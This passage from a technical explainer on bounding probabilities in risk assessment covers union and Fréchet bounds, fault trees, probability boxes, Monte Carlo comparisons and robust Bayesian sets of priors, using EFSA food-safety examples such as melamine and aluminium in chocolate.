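If neither input exceeds its limit, the intake is at most 10 × 0.2 = 2 mg/day. An intake above 2 mg/day therefore requires at least one input to exceed its limit, and the probability of that is below 10% + 5% = 15%. But an input can exceed its limit without pushing the intake above 2 mg/day. For example, a concentration of 12 mg/kg with a consumption of 0.1 kg/day gives an intake of only 1.2 mg/day. The true probability could equal the sum of the two input probabilities only if the inputs never exceeded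 their limits together and either excess always pushed the intake above 2 mg/day. The 15% upper bound may therefore be well above what a fuller analysis would find.

The argument applies only to a monotonic model, in which raising an input never lowers the output. Otherwise, the output might exceed its limit while every input was below its own. Too little of a vitamin can be as harmful as too much, for instance, so an upper limit on intake doesn't limit the harm. For such cases, Benford and colleagues (Annex B.13 of the longer Opinion) give each input both a lower and an upper limit, then find the smallest and largest outputs possible within those limits. If two inputs lie within their limits with probabilities of at least 95% and 90%, the output lies between those two values with a probability of at least 100% − (5% + 10%) = 85%. If raising an input always lowers the output, the assessors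 need only replace the input with its reciprocal or its negative.

The annex does this with body weight in a calculation for melamine. It concerns the worst-case exposure of one-year-olds who eat chocolate made with contaminated milk powder:

| Input (worst case) | Limit | Probability that the true value is beyond the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Melamine in milk powder | 3,750 mg/kg | at most 3.5% |
| Share of milk powder in chocolate | 0.295 | at most 2% |
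| Chocolate eaten per day | 0.095 kg | at most 2.5% |
| Body weight | 5.6 kg (beyond means below) | at most 2% |

Multiplying the first three limits and dividing by the fourth gives 18.8 mg per kg of body weight per day. The probability that the worst-case exposure exceeds this is at most 3.5 + 2 + 2.5 + 2 = 10%. If the four uncertainties were independent, the bound would be 9.6%, so allowing for every possible dependence raises it by less than half a percentage point.

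When exposure varies between children, the same annex uses the union bound twice, first for that variation and then for the assessors' uncertainty about the percentiles of each input. At most 2% of children are above the 98th percentile for concentration, and at most 1% are beyond the 99th percentile for each of the other three inputs. At most 5% are therefore beyond at least one of these percentiles, so the 95th percentile of exposure can't be higher than the exposure calculated from them. (The Opinion prints this inequality the wrong way round.) For the second use, each percentile has at most a 2.5% probability of being beyond a stated value. The four stated values give an exposure of 13.9 mg/kg, so the probability that the 95th percentile of exposure is above 13.9 mg/kg is at most 10%.

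When the upper bound on a probability is too high to help with a decision, assessors can try other limits. Suppose in the intake example they can also defend a probability below 2% that the concentration exceeds 15 mg/kg and one below 1% that consumption exceeds 0.3 kg/day. The probability that the intake exceeds 4.5 mg/day is then below 3%. Benford and colleagues accept this approach, provided that each bound is a genuine judgement and that different bounds for the same input don't conflict. Repeating the calculation at many limits gives bounds on a whole distribution, which the next section covers.

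### Why "both" is more sensitive than "either"

If concentration and consumption were independent, the upper bound on the probability that at least one exceeds its limit would be 1 − 0.90 × 0.95 = 14.5%, barely lower than the 15% bound without that assumption. The upper bound on the probability that *both* exceed their limits would fall from 5% to 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5%.

Assuming independence lowers the ceiling on "either" by only half a percentage point, from 15% to 14.5%, but lowers the ceiling on "both" by 4.5 points, from 5% to 0.5%. "Either" reaches 15% when the two excesses never occur together, and independence is close to that case because they then occur together with a probability of only 0.5%. "Both" reaches 5% when consumption is excessive only if concentration is too, which is far from independence. The contrast grows with the number of events. If each of three safeguards fails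 with a probability of at most 10%, the probability that at least one fails is at most 30% under any dependence and at most 27.1% under independence. The probability that all three fail is at most 10% under any dependence but at most 0.1% under independence.

An assessor who claims that several safeguards make disaster very unlikely is therefore relying mostly on the assumption that they fail independently, which engineers have learned to distrust. Ferson and colleagues list fire, flooding, vibration, contamination and a shared manufacturing history among the causes that can disable several components at once. They cite a handbook by Vesely and others for the claim that such common causes often outweigh random hardware failures.

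The contrast applies to upper bounds on unlikely events. For likely events, the probability of "or" can vary a lot with dependence. If two events each have a probability of 50%, the probability that at least one occurs can be anywhere from 50% to 100%, compared with 75% under independence.

### Bounds in a fault tree

A fault tree breaks an accident down into component failures joined by "and" and "or". Ferson and colleagues use one for a tank that a pump fills with compressed air. When the tank is full, a pressure switch should stop the pump through relay K2. If the switch fails, a timer should cut the power after 60 seconds. The tank ruptures if it is faulty, if K2 fails, or if both the pressure switch and the emergency shutdown fail. The shutdown fails if the on-switch, relay K1 or the timer fails.

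The failure probabilities per million uses are 5 for the tank, 100 each for the pressure switch and the timer, and 30 each for K1, K2 and the on-switch. The paper also gives them as ranges: 4.5–5.5 for the tank, 50–150 for the pressure switch and the timer, and 25–35 for the rest. The table goes up the tree one step at a time, and its last two columns use the Fréchet bounds.

| Event (per million uses) | Independent | Any dependence | Any dependence, inputs as ranges |
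|---|---|---|---|
| K1 or timer fails | 130 | 100–130 | 50–185 |
| Shutdown fails (the above, or on-switch) | 160 | 100–160 | 50–220 |
| Pressure switch and shutdown both fail | 0.016 | 0–100 | 0–150 |
| The above, or K2 fails | 30 | 30–130 | 25–185 |
| Tank ruptures (the above, or faulty tank) | 35 | 30–135 | 25–190 |

Most of the difference between 35 and 135 comes from the only "and" in the tree. The double failure in the third row is so rare under independence that it hardly matters, but under the worst dependence the shutdown fails every time the pressure switch does, so it is useless as a backup. An engineer who could study only one dependence should study the one between the pressure switch and the shutdown.

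Working step by step gives the tightest bounds here because each component appears only once. If one power supply appeared in two branches, the calculation would treat its failure as two separate events, and the range would still be valid but might be wider than necessary. Linear programming can find the tightest range in such cases, but the computation may be impractical for a large tree.

### Chains of conditional probabilities

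Assessors can avoid the weak bounds on "and" if they can judge each event on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened. For any three events, dependent or not,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

Annex B.18 of the Opinion by Benford and colleagues recommends this product for dependent questions and illustrates it with point probabilities. The method also works for ranges. A product of non-negative numbers never falls when one of its factors rises, so multiplying the lower limits gives a lower limit for the whole chain, and multiplying the upper limits gives an upper limit. This doesn't require independence, because the conditional probabilities already include the influence of earlier events on later ones. De Finetti's doctor example is such a chain. The 25–40% was the probability of a cure *if* the doctor visited, so the result of 20–38% holds however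 closely the two events are connected.

Suppose a panel judges that a batch of food has a 5–20% chance of being contaminated, that inspectors would have a 10–30% chance of missing the contamination, and that a contaminated batch they missed would have a 20–50% chance of making someone ill. The probability of the whole sequence is between 0.1% and 3%. If 20%, 30% and 50% were instead upper bounds on the probabilities of three events judged separately, the panel could conclude only that the probability of all three was at most 20%.

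The lower ceiling depends on the conditional judgements, which are easy to get wrong. The 30% might come from trials with common contaminants, but a batch that became contaminated despite the factory's precautions may well contain something unusual, which inspectors might miss 80% of the time. The ceiling would then be 8%. Multi-premise arguments about AI catastrophe, discussed in a later section, risk the same error.

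Long chains also magnify imprecision. If each of five steps has a probability of 40–80%, the probability of the whole chain is about 1–33%. An upper bound on one chain limits the probability of only one route to an outcome. If people could also fall ill because a shop stored the food badly, and the probability of that is at most 2%, the union bound gives a total of at most 3% + 2% = 5%. This total doesn't include routes that nobody listed.

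Chains can also handle "or", since "at least one" is the opposite of "neither". In an example from Annex B.18, a chemical is hazardous to a person who belongs to a certain genetic subgroup and whose body turns the chemical into toxic product A or B. The probabilities are 30% for A, 20% for B and 5% for belonging to the subgroup. Assuming independence gives 44% for at least one toxic product and 2.2% for the hazard, whereas the Fréchet bounds for the hazard are 0–5%. Suppose the assessors judge that if the body doesn't produce A, the probability that it doesn't produce B either is 80–90%. The probability of neither is then 0.70 × 0.80 to 0.70 × 0.90, or 56–63%, which leaves 37–44% for at least one. If belonging to the subgroup is independent of whether the body produces A or B, the probability of the hazard is about 1.9–2.2%.

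### What partial knowledge of dependence buys

The Guidance by Benford and colleagues warns that a calculation that allows for every dependence often produces a wide range. The Opinion adds that the range may be too wide to use whichever limits the assessors try, and that they then have to specify full probability distributions. Assessors who don't know the exact dependence can sometimes still defend a judgement about its direction. For example, parts with the same maker and repair history are more likely to fail together, while a backup that is used only when the main system is idle may wear out at a different time. The table shows the effect of such a judgement on the intake example, taking 10% and 5% as exact probabilities.

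| Judgement about dependence | At least one limit exceeded | Both exceeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10–15% | 0–5% |
| One excess makes the other no more likely | 14.5–15% | 0–0.5% |
| Independent | 14.5% | 0.5% |
| One excess makes the other no less likely | 10–14.5% | 0.5–5% |
| Consumption is excessive only when concentration is | 10% | 5% |

The upper bound on the probability that both events occur falls below 5% if positive dependence can be ruled out, but stays at 5% if only negative dependence can be. Positive dependence is often hard to rule out, because shared causes usually produce it.

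Ferson and colleagues conclude that analysts should make no assumption about dependence by default, and should assume independence only where they can justify it. The Guidance takes a similar position. It accepts independence if there is good reason to think all the dependencies are negligible, and otherwise calls for estimating them from data or expert judgement.

Such an estimate might be a correlation coefficient r, which fixes the probability of both events at ab + r√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b)). In the intake example, a modest correlation of 0.2 raises the probability of "both" from 0.5% to 1.8% but lowers the probability of "either" only from 14.5% to 13.2%.

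However, "correlation" has more than one definition. In one version of the pressure-tank calculation, Ferson and colleagues assume a correlation of 0.15 between the failures of the pressure switch and the shutdown, and still get a rupture probability of almost exactly 35 per million. They use Frank's formula, which leaves very rare events nearly independent at that correlation. With the ordinary coefficient above, a correlation of 0.15 makes the double failure about a thousand times more likely than under independence, and the rupture probability could be as high as 52 per million.

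## Probability boxes

Repeating EFSA's intake calculation at several limits gives a bound at each one, such as below 15% at 2 mg/day and below 3% at 4.5 mg/day. A probability box, or p-box, holds such bounds for every possible limit. In probability bounds analysis, analysts can add, multiply and compare whole boxes.

### Reading the two curves

A cumulative distribution curve F(x) gives the probability that a quantity X is at most x, so it climbs from 0 to 1 as x increases. A p-box consists of two such curves, G and H, and the analyst takes the true curve to lie between them:

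G(x) ≤ F(x) ≤ H(x) for every x.

On a graph, H is the left edge of the box and G is the right edge, because H reaches any given height at a smaller x than G does.

Suppose that the normal curves from the earlier credal-set example, with a standard deviation of 2 mg/kg and an average between 5 and 7, now describe how exposure varies between people. The left-hand edge of the box is the curve centred on 5, and the right-hand edge is the curve centred on 7. Reading the box vertically at 10 mg/kg gives heights of 99.4% and 93.3%, so between 0.6% and 6.7% of people exceed 10 mg/kg. Reading it horizontally at a height of 95% gives exposures of 8.3 and 10.3 mg/kg, so the 95th percentile is between those values. The edges slope because exposure varies between people, and there is a gap between them because the assessors do not know the average exactly. Learning the exact average would close the gap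 without removing the slope.

A p-box holds less information than the credal set behind it. For the probability that X falls between a and b, Tindemans and Strbac (2013), in *Robust estimation of risks from small samples*, give the bounds

max(0, G(b) − H(a)) ≤ P(a < X ≤ b) ≤ H(b) − G(a).

In the example, this means that between 0% and 30% of people have exposures between 8 and 10 mg/kg. An assessor who also knows that the curve is normal with a standard deviation of 2 can narrow this to between 6% and 24%. The box alone also allows curves of other shapes, including one in which nobody has an exposure between 8 and 10 mg/kg.

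### Three ways to build a p-box

The example used a named distribution with an interval for one parameter. *Constructing Probability Boxes and Dempster-Shafer Structures* (Ferson, Kreinovich and colleagues, 2003) describes this method and several others. If the standard deviation is also uncertain, say between 2 and 3, the edges of the box consist of pieces of four normal curves, and the share of people above 10 mg/kg could be as high as 16%. The method requires a good reason for assuming the distribution's shape. A sum of many small independent effects is roughly normal, for instance, but Ferson and colleagues complain that analysts often rely on this result without checking that the effects are independent and of similar size.

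Assessors who can't defend any shape may still know a range and a mean. Suppose that exposures lie between 0 and 50 mg/kg and average 2. If a share p of people have exposures of 10 or more, they alone bring the average to at least 10p. Since the average is 2, p is at most 20%. This is Markov's inequality. For a quantity with smallest value m and mean μ, it becomes

P(X ≥ x) ≤ (μ − m)/(x − m) for x above μ.

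The 20% bound is reached if one person in five has an exposure of exactly 10 mg/kg and everyone else has none. The maximum of 50 gives the other edge of the box. For example, at least 2% of people must exceed 1 mg/kg, because a smaller group couldn't raise the average to 2 even if each of its members had an exposure of 50 and everyone else had 1.

The mean alone gives an upper bound of "at most 5%" only at 40 mg/kg. The table shows how far the upper bound at 10 mg/kg would fall if more were known.

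| What the assessors know | Highest share at 10 mg/kg or more |
|---|---|
| No negative values, mean 2 | 20% |
| The same, and higher exposures are always rarer than lower ones | 10% |
| No negative values, mean 2, standard deviation 2 | 5.9% |
| Exponential distribution with mean 2 | 0.7% |

An analyst who picks the exponential distribution for convenience therefore gets a figure about thirty times lower than the mean alone justifies. Ferson and colleagues also urge care with the range, because the largest observed value may be far below the largest possible one.

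The third method starts from data. Ferson and colleagues use a sample of 15 measurements ranging from 3 to 38. They plot the share of measurements at or below each value, which gives a staircase, and take the width of a band around it from a standard table for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. For 15 measurements, a 95% band extends 33.8 percentage points above and below the staircase. No measurement was above 38, but the band allows up to 34% of the population to be above that value. Narrowing the band to ±5 points would take roughly 740 measurements. The band has to hold at every value simultaneously, so a bound for one threshold chosen in advance can be much tighter.

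Measurement error widens the box further. If a reading is 15 ± 4, the analyst uses 11 for the left edge and 19 for the right. A reading "below the detection limit" becomes the interval from zero to that limit, so the analyst doesn't have to replace it with half the limit, as is commonly done.

A confidence band is a weaker input than a range and a mean. If the range and mean are right, the box certainly encloses the true curve, whereas a 95% band encloses it in 95% of random samples. Ferson and colleagues said in 2003 that there was still no theory for carrying such bands through a calculation. The union bound gives a rough answer. Two 95% bands both enclose their true curves in at least 90% of samples, so a box calculated from them encloses the true result at least that often.

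The band also extends indefinitely to the right until someone sets a maximum. In the sample of 15, each 10-unit increase in the assumed maximum raises the highest possible average by 3.4. Tindemans and Strbac face the same difficulty with electricity blackouts, which are rare and occasionally enormous. Methods that resample past observations can't produce a blackout larger than any in the data. Tindemans and Strbac instead estimate how much probability falls between neighbouring observations, or beyond the largest one, without specifying where in that range it lies.

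### Adding p-boxes

To add two p-boxes, a program first cuts each of them into horizontal slices. A slice that is 1% high runs from the left-hand edge to the right-hand edge, and it represents a 1% probability located somewhere in that interval. Two slices per box are enough to show the method. Suppose a person's daily intake of a chemical from food A has a 50% probability of being between 1 and 2 mg and a 50% probability of being between 2 and 4 mg. For food B, the intervals are 0 to 1 mg and 3 to 5 mg. If the two intakes are independent, each combination has a probability of 25%:

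| | B: 0–1 mg | B: 3–5 mg |
|---|---|---|
| **A: 1–2 mg** | 1–3 mg | 4–7 mg |
| **A: 2–4 mg** | 2–5 mg | 5–9 mg |

The probability that the total exceeds 4.5 mg is between 25% and 75%. It is at least 25% because only the interval 5–9 is entirely above 4.5, and at most 75% because only 1–3 is entirely below it. Subtraction, multiplication and division work the same way.

Two boxes of 100 slices each give 10,000 combinations, which the program merges back into 100 before the next step. It rounds outwards throughout, so the approximation can widen the result but cannot exclude the true answer. For example, if X and Y are independent and each uniform between 0 and 1, meaning that all values in that range are equally likely, the probability that their sum exceeds 1.8 is exactly 2%. Ten slices per variable give bounds of 1% and 3%, and a hundred give 1.9% and 2.1%.

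If the dependence is unknown, the four combinations in the table need not have equal probabilities. For example, people who eat a lot of A might always eat little of B, and people who eat little of A might always eat a lot of B. Every total would then be in 4–7 or 2–5. Both intervals contain values above and below 4.5, so the range of 25–75% widens to 0–100%.

The Soviet mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov asked how widely the distribution of a sum can vary when only the separate distributions are known, and G. D. Makarov answered him in the early 1980s. The upper bound applies the union bound many times over. Split the total z into any two parts, x and y. If X + Y exceeds z, then either X exceeds x or Y exceeds y, so the probability is at most P(X > x) + P(Y > y). This holds for every split, and the analyst may use the best one:

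P(X + Y > z) ≤ the smallest value of P(X > x) + P(Y > y) over all x + y = z.

For the two uniform variables and a total of 1.8, splitting the total evenly gives 10% + 10% = 20%, and no other split gives a smaller figure. Makarov proved that a bound found in this way can't be tightened without information about dependence. Downs and Williamson's *Probabilistic arithmetic. I* (1990) provides numerical methods for calculating such bounds for sums, differences, products and quotients.

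It is worth seeing how the sum can get to 20%:

| Relationship between X and Y | Probability that X + Y is at least 1.8 |
|---|---|
| Y = 1 − X | 0% |
| Independent | 2% |
| Y = X | 10% |
| Y = X up to 0.8, then Y = 1.8 − X | 20% |

In the last row, X is above 0.8 with probability 20%, and whenever it is, Y equals 1.8 − X, so the sum is exactly 1.8. (The probability of a sum strictly above 1.8 can be made as close to 20% as one likes.) Y is still uniform between 0 and 1. The correlation coefficient is 0.98, slightly lower than in the row above, but the probability of reaching 1.8 is twice as high. Perfect correlation doesn't maximize this probability because it pairs the largest values of X and Y with each other, which gives sums well above 1.8, when each could be paired with a smaller value and still reach 1.8.

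### Comparison with Monte Carlo simulation

Most risk analysts would use Monte Carlo simulation for these calculations. The computer draws a random value for each input, computes the output, and repeats this thousands of times. For the two uniform variables, 10,000 independent draws would give about 2%, usually within 0.3 percentage points. More draws would bring the estimate closer to 2% but would never show that the true probability might be 20%, because the simulation draws the two variables independently.

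Ferson (1996), in *What Monte Carlo Methods Cannot Do*, gives a similar example with a product. A and B are lognormally distributed, with medians of 2 and 5. Simulation with independent draws gives a 6.5% probability that AB exceeds 14, whereas the bounds for unknown dependence are 0% and 25%. Some analysts try to explore the possible dependencies by rerunning the simulation with every correlation from −1 to +1. Ferson objects that this covers only a small fraction of them. It would miss the one in the last row of the table above.

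Simulation also needs a distribution for every input. Ferson asked a risk analysis mailing list for the product of two numbers, one known only to be between 0.2 and 0.4 and the other between 0.3 and 0.5. About two thirds of the 55 people who replied gave the interval from 0.06 to 0.2. Almost a third preferred a probabilistic method, and most of those simulated the product with uniform distributions. That simulation gives only a 2.6% probability that the product exceeds 0.18, although the stated ranges allow a product as high as 0.2. In another of Ferson's examples, a quantity with a known distribution is multiplied by a number known only to lie in an interval. Replacing the interval with a uniform distribution gives a 15% probability that the product is below 1, but the true probability could be as high as 50%.

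Two-dimensional Monte Carlo simulation separates ignorance from variability. An outer loop draws values for the uncertain parameters, such as the average exposure, and an inner loop simulates individual people for each set of values. The result is a bundle of curves, one for each set. In the exposure example, if the average is equally likely to be anywhere from 5 to 7 mg/kg, the share of people above 10 mg/kg has an expected value of 2.7% and a 95% probability of being below 6.1%. The p-box gives only the range of 0.6–6.7%.

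The two methods have similar upper limits when one parameter is uncertain, but the limits can be far apart when many are. If the outer loop draws ten parameters independently and uniformly, the chance that all ten land in the worst tenth of their ranges is one in ten billion, so in practice the simulation will never produce the case that determines the edge of the p-box. If the parameters are independent, that case deserves little weight and the p-box is too pessimistic. But if one flawed study supplied all ten ranges, they could easily be wrong together.

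P-boxes also avoid some technical problems because constructing them doesn't involve randomly drawing parameter values. Suppose a uniform distribution has a minimum between 1 and 4 and a maximum between 3 and 6. If an outer loop draws the two independently, the minimum will exceed the maximum about once in 18 draws, and the analyst must decide how to handle those cases.

### Repeated variables and the tightest bounds

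Bounds may become too wide if the same variable appears twice in a formula. Suppose someone gets 1–2 mg of a chemical from each of two foods, A and B, and we want the share that comes from A, which is A/(A + B). Interval arithmetic divides 1–2 by 2–4 and gives 25–100%. But the 100% comes from setting A to 2 in the numerator and to 1 in the denominator, and A can't have two values at once. Writing the share as 1/(1 + B/A) uses each variable only once and gives 33–67%, the true range.

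With probabilities, the error can go in either direction. If X is again uniform between 0 and 1, then X + X is 2X, which exceeds 1.8 with a probability of 10%. A program that treats the two appearances of X as separate variables gives 0–20% if it leaves their dependence unknown, which is correct but wide, and 2% if it assumes they are independent, which is wrong. Assuming independence is therefore dangerous when a variable repeats, even if all the different variables in the formula are independent. Ferson and colleagues recommend rearranging the formula to remove the repetition. If that is impossible, they often treat the repeated appearances as perfectly correlated, which gives the correct 10% here.

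A calculated p-box is *rigorous* if it is sure to contain the true curve whenever the inputs and the model are right. It is *best possible* if making it any narrower would exclude a curve that fits the inputs. The 25–100% range for food A's share is rigorous but not best possible. Makarov's bounds have both properties for a single operation, and a chain of operations can keep both if no variable repeats.

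Even a best possible p-box contains curves that can't occur. For the two uniform variables with unknown dependence, the right-hand edge is a uniform distribution from 1 to 2, whose average is 1.5. But X and Y each average 0.5, so their sum must average 1 under any dependence. Different dependences reach the edge at different points, such as 1.5 and 1.8, but none follows the whole edge. An analyst who used the edge to calculate an expected loss would therefore overstate the loss. The problem is greater for the box built earlier from a range of 0–50 mg/kg and a mean of 2, because its edges alone allow any mean from 0.04 to 8.4.

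The remedy is to keep the mean alongside the box. *Distribution-free risk analysis* provides formulas that carry means and similar summaries through a calculation without assuming anything about dependence. Combining these formulas with interval arithmetic gives better results than either method alone.

### Aluminium in chocolate

Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment tested EFSA's uncertainty methods by assessing how much aluminium children under five get from chocolate and cocoa. The tolerable weekly intake is 1 mg per kilogram of body weight. Raices Cruz and colleagues reworked this assessment to compare point probabilities with bounded ones. They multiplied the amount a child eats from each of seven product groups by the aluminium concentration in that group, then added the results. The consumption data were from 2001–2002, so they needed expert judgement about how consumption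 had changed by 2017.

A two-dimensional simulation, with 10,000 draws in each loop, gave a 98% probability that fewer than 5 in 10,000 children exceed the tolerable intake. Replacing three of the precise judgements behind the model with ranges then produced a p-box for the share of children over the tolerable intake. For example, the experts' 25th percentile for the change in consumption, −15%, was replaced with a range from −20% to −10%. Reading the p-box horizontally at a height of 98% gives a probability of at least 98% that fewer than 120 in 10,000 children exceed the tolerable intake.

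| Certainty | Children over the limit, precise judgements | Children over the limit, ranges |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4 in 10,000 | 98 in 10,000 |
| 98% | 5 in 10,000 | 120 in 10,000 |

The upper bound is about 24 times higher with ranges. Raices Cruz and colleagues chose the ranges to illustrate the method, without asking experts, so the result isn't a finding about the safety of chocolate. The 120 comes from taking the upper ends of two of those ranges. The increase shows how strongly a very low figure can depend on judgements that look like technical details.

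They published their code as a package for the statistical language R. Ferson, Hajagos and colleagues (2005) wrote Constructor, a Windows program for building p-boxes from data and judgement. Free packages for arithmetic on p-boxes include ProbabilityBoundsAnalysis.jl for the Julia language and pba for Python.

### Are intervals the right input?

Raices Cruz and colleagues object to using p-boxes to describe how something varies, such as exposure between people. Giving an interval for a parameter means assuming that the parameter has no chance of being outside it. In the exposure example, the ceiling of 6.7% holds only if the average is certain to be between 5 and 7 mg/kg. Few experts could promise that, and Ferson and colleagues themselves cite research in which the true value fell outside the ranges people were 98% sure of 20–45% of the time.

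Assessors can include the probability that the average lies outside their interval, but this raises the bound. If they are 95% sure that the average is between 5 and 7 and say nothing about the other 5%, the probability that a randomly chosen person exceeds 10 mg/kg is at most 0.95 × 6.7% + 5%, or about 11%. If they are only 80% sure, the bound rises to about 25%, of which 20 percentage points come from doubt about the interval.

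The second objection is that an interval doesn't show which of its values are more likely. If the assessors have survey data that make an average near 5.5 much more likely than one near 7, the p-box is the same as it would be without the data. Raices Cruz and colleagues conclude that p-boxes suit cases where experts state intervals directly and nobody has updated them with data through Bayes' rule. They prefer to update a set of prior distributions when data are available, as is usual in scientific assessments.

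Flage, Aven and Berner (2018) used one simple example to compare probability bounds analysis with subjective probabilities. In the exposure case, the expected share of 2.7% is easier to use than the p-box's range of 0.6–6.7%, but its precision comes from treating all possible values of the average as equally likely, an assumption that needs justification.

Ferson and Ginzburg (1996), in *Different methods are needed to propagate ignorance and variability*, argue that assuming an even spread of probability often cannot be justified. They want analysts to treat variability and ignorance separately, but say that the usual two-dimensional simulation often requires unjustified assumptions. Ferson adds that public health decisions should rest on how often harm occurs, with honest bounds where this is unknown, and that an analyst's personal beliefs should not enter the calculation. He admits that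 most probability theorists disagree with him and regard all probability as a measure of belief.

Raices Cruz and colleagues reply that every assessment involves subjective judgement, since someone has to choose the statistical model. Choosing an interval's endpoints also takes judgement, but less than specifying a full distribution, which also needs a weight for every value inside the interval. A p-box discards any evidence assessors have for those weights. Without such evidence, assessors who use a full distribution have to invent the weights, and a low probability calculated from them may be low only because of the weights they chose.

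## Updating a set of prior distributions

An interval for a parameter cannot reflect data that favour some of its values over others, so robust Bayesian analysis replaces the interval with a set of probability distributions. The assessors choose several prior distributions to describe the parameter before they look at the data. They then update each one by Bayes' rule and report the smallest and largest resulting probabilities.

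Suppose a panel estimates that a batch of food has a 1–10% chance of being contaminated. A test detects 90% of contaminated batches and gives a false alarm for 5% of clean ones.

| | Prior of 1% | Prior of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| After a positive test | 15% | 67% |
| After a negative test | 0.1% | 1.2% |

Priors between 1% and 10% give results between those for the two endpoints, so the panel's new range is 15–67% after a positive test and 0.1–1.2% after a negative one. The prior odds at the endpoints, 1 to 99 and 1 to 9, differ by a factor of 11. Bayes' rule multiplies both by 18 after a positive test and divides both by 9.5 after a negative one, so they still differ by a factor of 11. In probability, that factor is a gap of about one percentage point near zero and more than fifty points in the middle of the scale.

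Walley called this procedure the generalised Bayes rule. For an event A and evidence B, the lower probability is

L(A given B) = the smallest value of P(A and B)/P(B) over all distributions P in the set,

and the upper probability is the largest value. Gong and Meng (2017), in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, prove that nobody can use the rule to force a sure loss on the assessor by combining bets made before and after the evidence arrives.

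### A sensitivity check or a statement of belief

Raices Cruz and colleagues explain that analysts use this calculation for two purposes. Many believe one prior and try others to see whether the conclusion depends on it. A panel whose own prior for the batch is 3% would report a 0.3% probability of contamination after a negative test. It might add that priors from 1% to 10% give 0.1–1.2%, to show how much the result depends on the prior, but its answer would still be 0.3%.

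Other analysts use the set of priors to express what they believe. A panel that cannot settle on a prior between 1% and 10% reports the whole range of updated probabilities instead of a single figure such as 0.3%, or reports "at most 1.2%" if only the upper limit matters. The set then needs more justification than in a sensitivity check, where it is enough to try the alternatives a critic might propose. As with any credal set, the panel must be able to defend its choice of which priors to leave out. Including a prior of 20%, for instance, would raise the upper limit to 2.6%.

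### Contaminating a single prior

One way to build a set is to start from a single prior P and admit that part of it may be wrong. The *epsilon-contamination class* contains every mixture

(1 − ε)P + εQ,

where ε is the share of the prior that the assessor won't vouch for and Q can be any distribution. Al-Labadi and Evans (2015), in *Optimal Robustness Results for Some Bayesian Procedures*, give formulas for the resulting bounds, which they credit to the statistician Peter Huber. For a set A of parameter values,

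upper probability = (p + e·r(A)) / (1 + e·r(A)),

lower probability = p / (1 + e·r(not A)).

Here p is the posterior probability of A under the original prior, and e is ε/(1 − ε). The ratio r(A) is the highest probability that any value in A gives the data, divided by the average probability of the data under P. The upper limit comes from a Q that puts all its weight on the value in A that makes the data most probable, and the lower limit from a Q that puts all its weight on the value outside A that does so.

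Suppose 100 trials produce no events, and the assessor wants to know whether the true event rate is above 3%. A uniform prior treats all rates from 0 to 100% as equally likely, and gives a posterior probability of 4.6% that the rate exceeds 3%. This appears to support a conclusion of "at most 5%". But at a rate just above 3%, the chance of seeing no events in 100 trials is 4.8%, while its average under the uniform prior is only 1 in 101. The ratio r(A) is therefore 4.8. If the assessor doubts a tenth of the prior, e is 1/9 and the upper probability is

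(0.046 + 4.8/9) / (1 + 4.8/9) ≈ 38%.

The uniform prior puts most of its weight on high rates that the data nearly rule out. A contaminating prior concentrated just above 3% puts no weight on those rates, so its influence grows after updating.

A spike just above 3% may be a prior that nobody would hold. Analysts can restrict Q to distributions they find plausible, and *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems* (2019) defines the class with such a restriction. Allowing more freedom instead can make the posterior range useless. *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (2013) contrasts two kinds of set. Conclusions are often robust when analysts vary a few parameters of a familiar family, such as the mean and variance of a normal curve, but they can be extremely sensitive when analysts fix a few features of the prior and leave infinitely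 many free. The stability results in the 2019 paper are consistent with this because they concern priors that are close to each other, and priors that share a few features can differ greatly everywhere else.

### Beta priors with a free mean

A more restricted set suits data that consist of events and non-events. A beta distribution is a flexible curve for an unknown rate between 0 and 1. Two numbers describe it: its mean t, which is the assessor's expected rate, and its strength s, which measures how many trials' worth of evidence the prior represents. After k events in n trials, the mean becomes

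(st + k)/(s + n).

This is the event rate in the real trials combined with s imaginary ones, a share t of which were events. It is also the probability of an event on the next trial.

An assessor with no opinion about the rate can fix s and let t take any value between 0 and 1. The probability of an event on the next trial is then between k/(s + n) and (k + s)/(s + n). With s = 2 and no events in 100 trials, the limits are 0 and 2/102, or about 2%. Counting both imaginary trials as events gives the upper limit. Walter and Coolen (2016), in *Sets of Priors Reflecting Prior-Data Conflict and Agreement*, note that this choice of priors corresponds to Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model.

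The data don't determine s. The upper limit falls to 1% with s = 1 and rises to 9% with s = 10. The 2% is also a limit on the *expected* rate, and the rate itself may well be higher. Under the same set of priors, the probability that the rate exceeds 2% could be as high as 40%, and the probability that it exceeds 5% as high as 3.6%.

The two classes give quite different answers to the earlier question about a rate above 3%:

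| Priors | Probability that the rate exceeds 3% |
|---|---|
| Uniform prior alone | 4.6% |
| Uniform, 1% contaminated | 2.3–9.0% |
| Uniform, 10% contaminated | 0.4–38% |
| Beta, s = 2, any mean | 0–19% |

All four rows use the same 100 trials. Only the assessor with the single uniform prior can say "at most 5%", and a reader who sees that conclusion without the prior can't know how much of it came from the data. (A later section covers the classical bound for zero events, which uses no prior.)

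### When the data contradict the prior

*Bayesian Nonparametric System Reliability using Sets of Priors* (2016) illustrates how a single beta prior can lead to a posterior that hides a conflict between the prior and the data. The prior has a mean of 75% and a strength of 8, and 16 observations follow. If 12 of the 16 are successes, as the prior mean predicts, the posterior mean is (6 + 12)/24 = 75%. If none are, Bayes' rule averages the prior mean with the observed rate of 0%, giving a posterior mean of 6/24 = 25%. Both posteriors have a standard deviation of 8.7 percentage points, so the assessor looks equally sure in both cases.

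Statisticians call this *prior-data conflict*. It should make an assessor less sure, since either the prior was badly wrong or something is wrong with the data, and 16 observations aren't enough to show which. Walter and Coolen show that a set of priors with a fixed strength doesn't reflect this doubt, because the width of its posterior range depends only on the number of trials, however surprising the results.

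Walter had already proposed a remedy with another co-author, Augustin, which is to let the strength vary too. If the prior means run from t₁ to t₂ and the strengths from s₁ to s₂, the width of the range for the posterior mean is

s₂(t₂ − t₁)/(s₂ + n) + d·n(s₂ − s₁)/((s₁ + n)(s₂ + n)),

where d is the distance between the observed success rate and the nearest prior mean. The second term is zero when the data fall within the range of prior means and grows as they move away from it. The table shows its effect after 16 observations, for prior means of 70–80%.

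| | 12 successes | No successes |
|---|---|---|
| Strength 8 | 73–77% | 23–27% |
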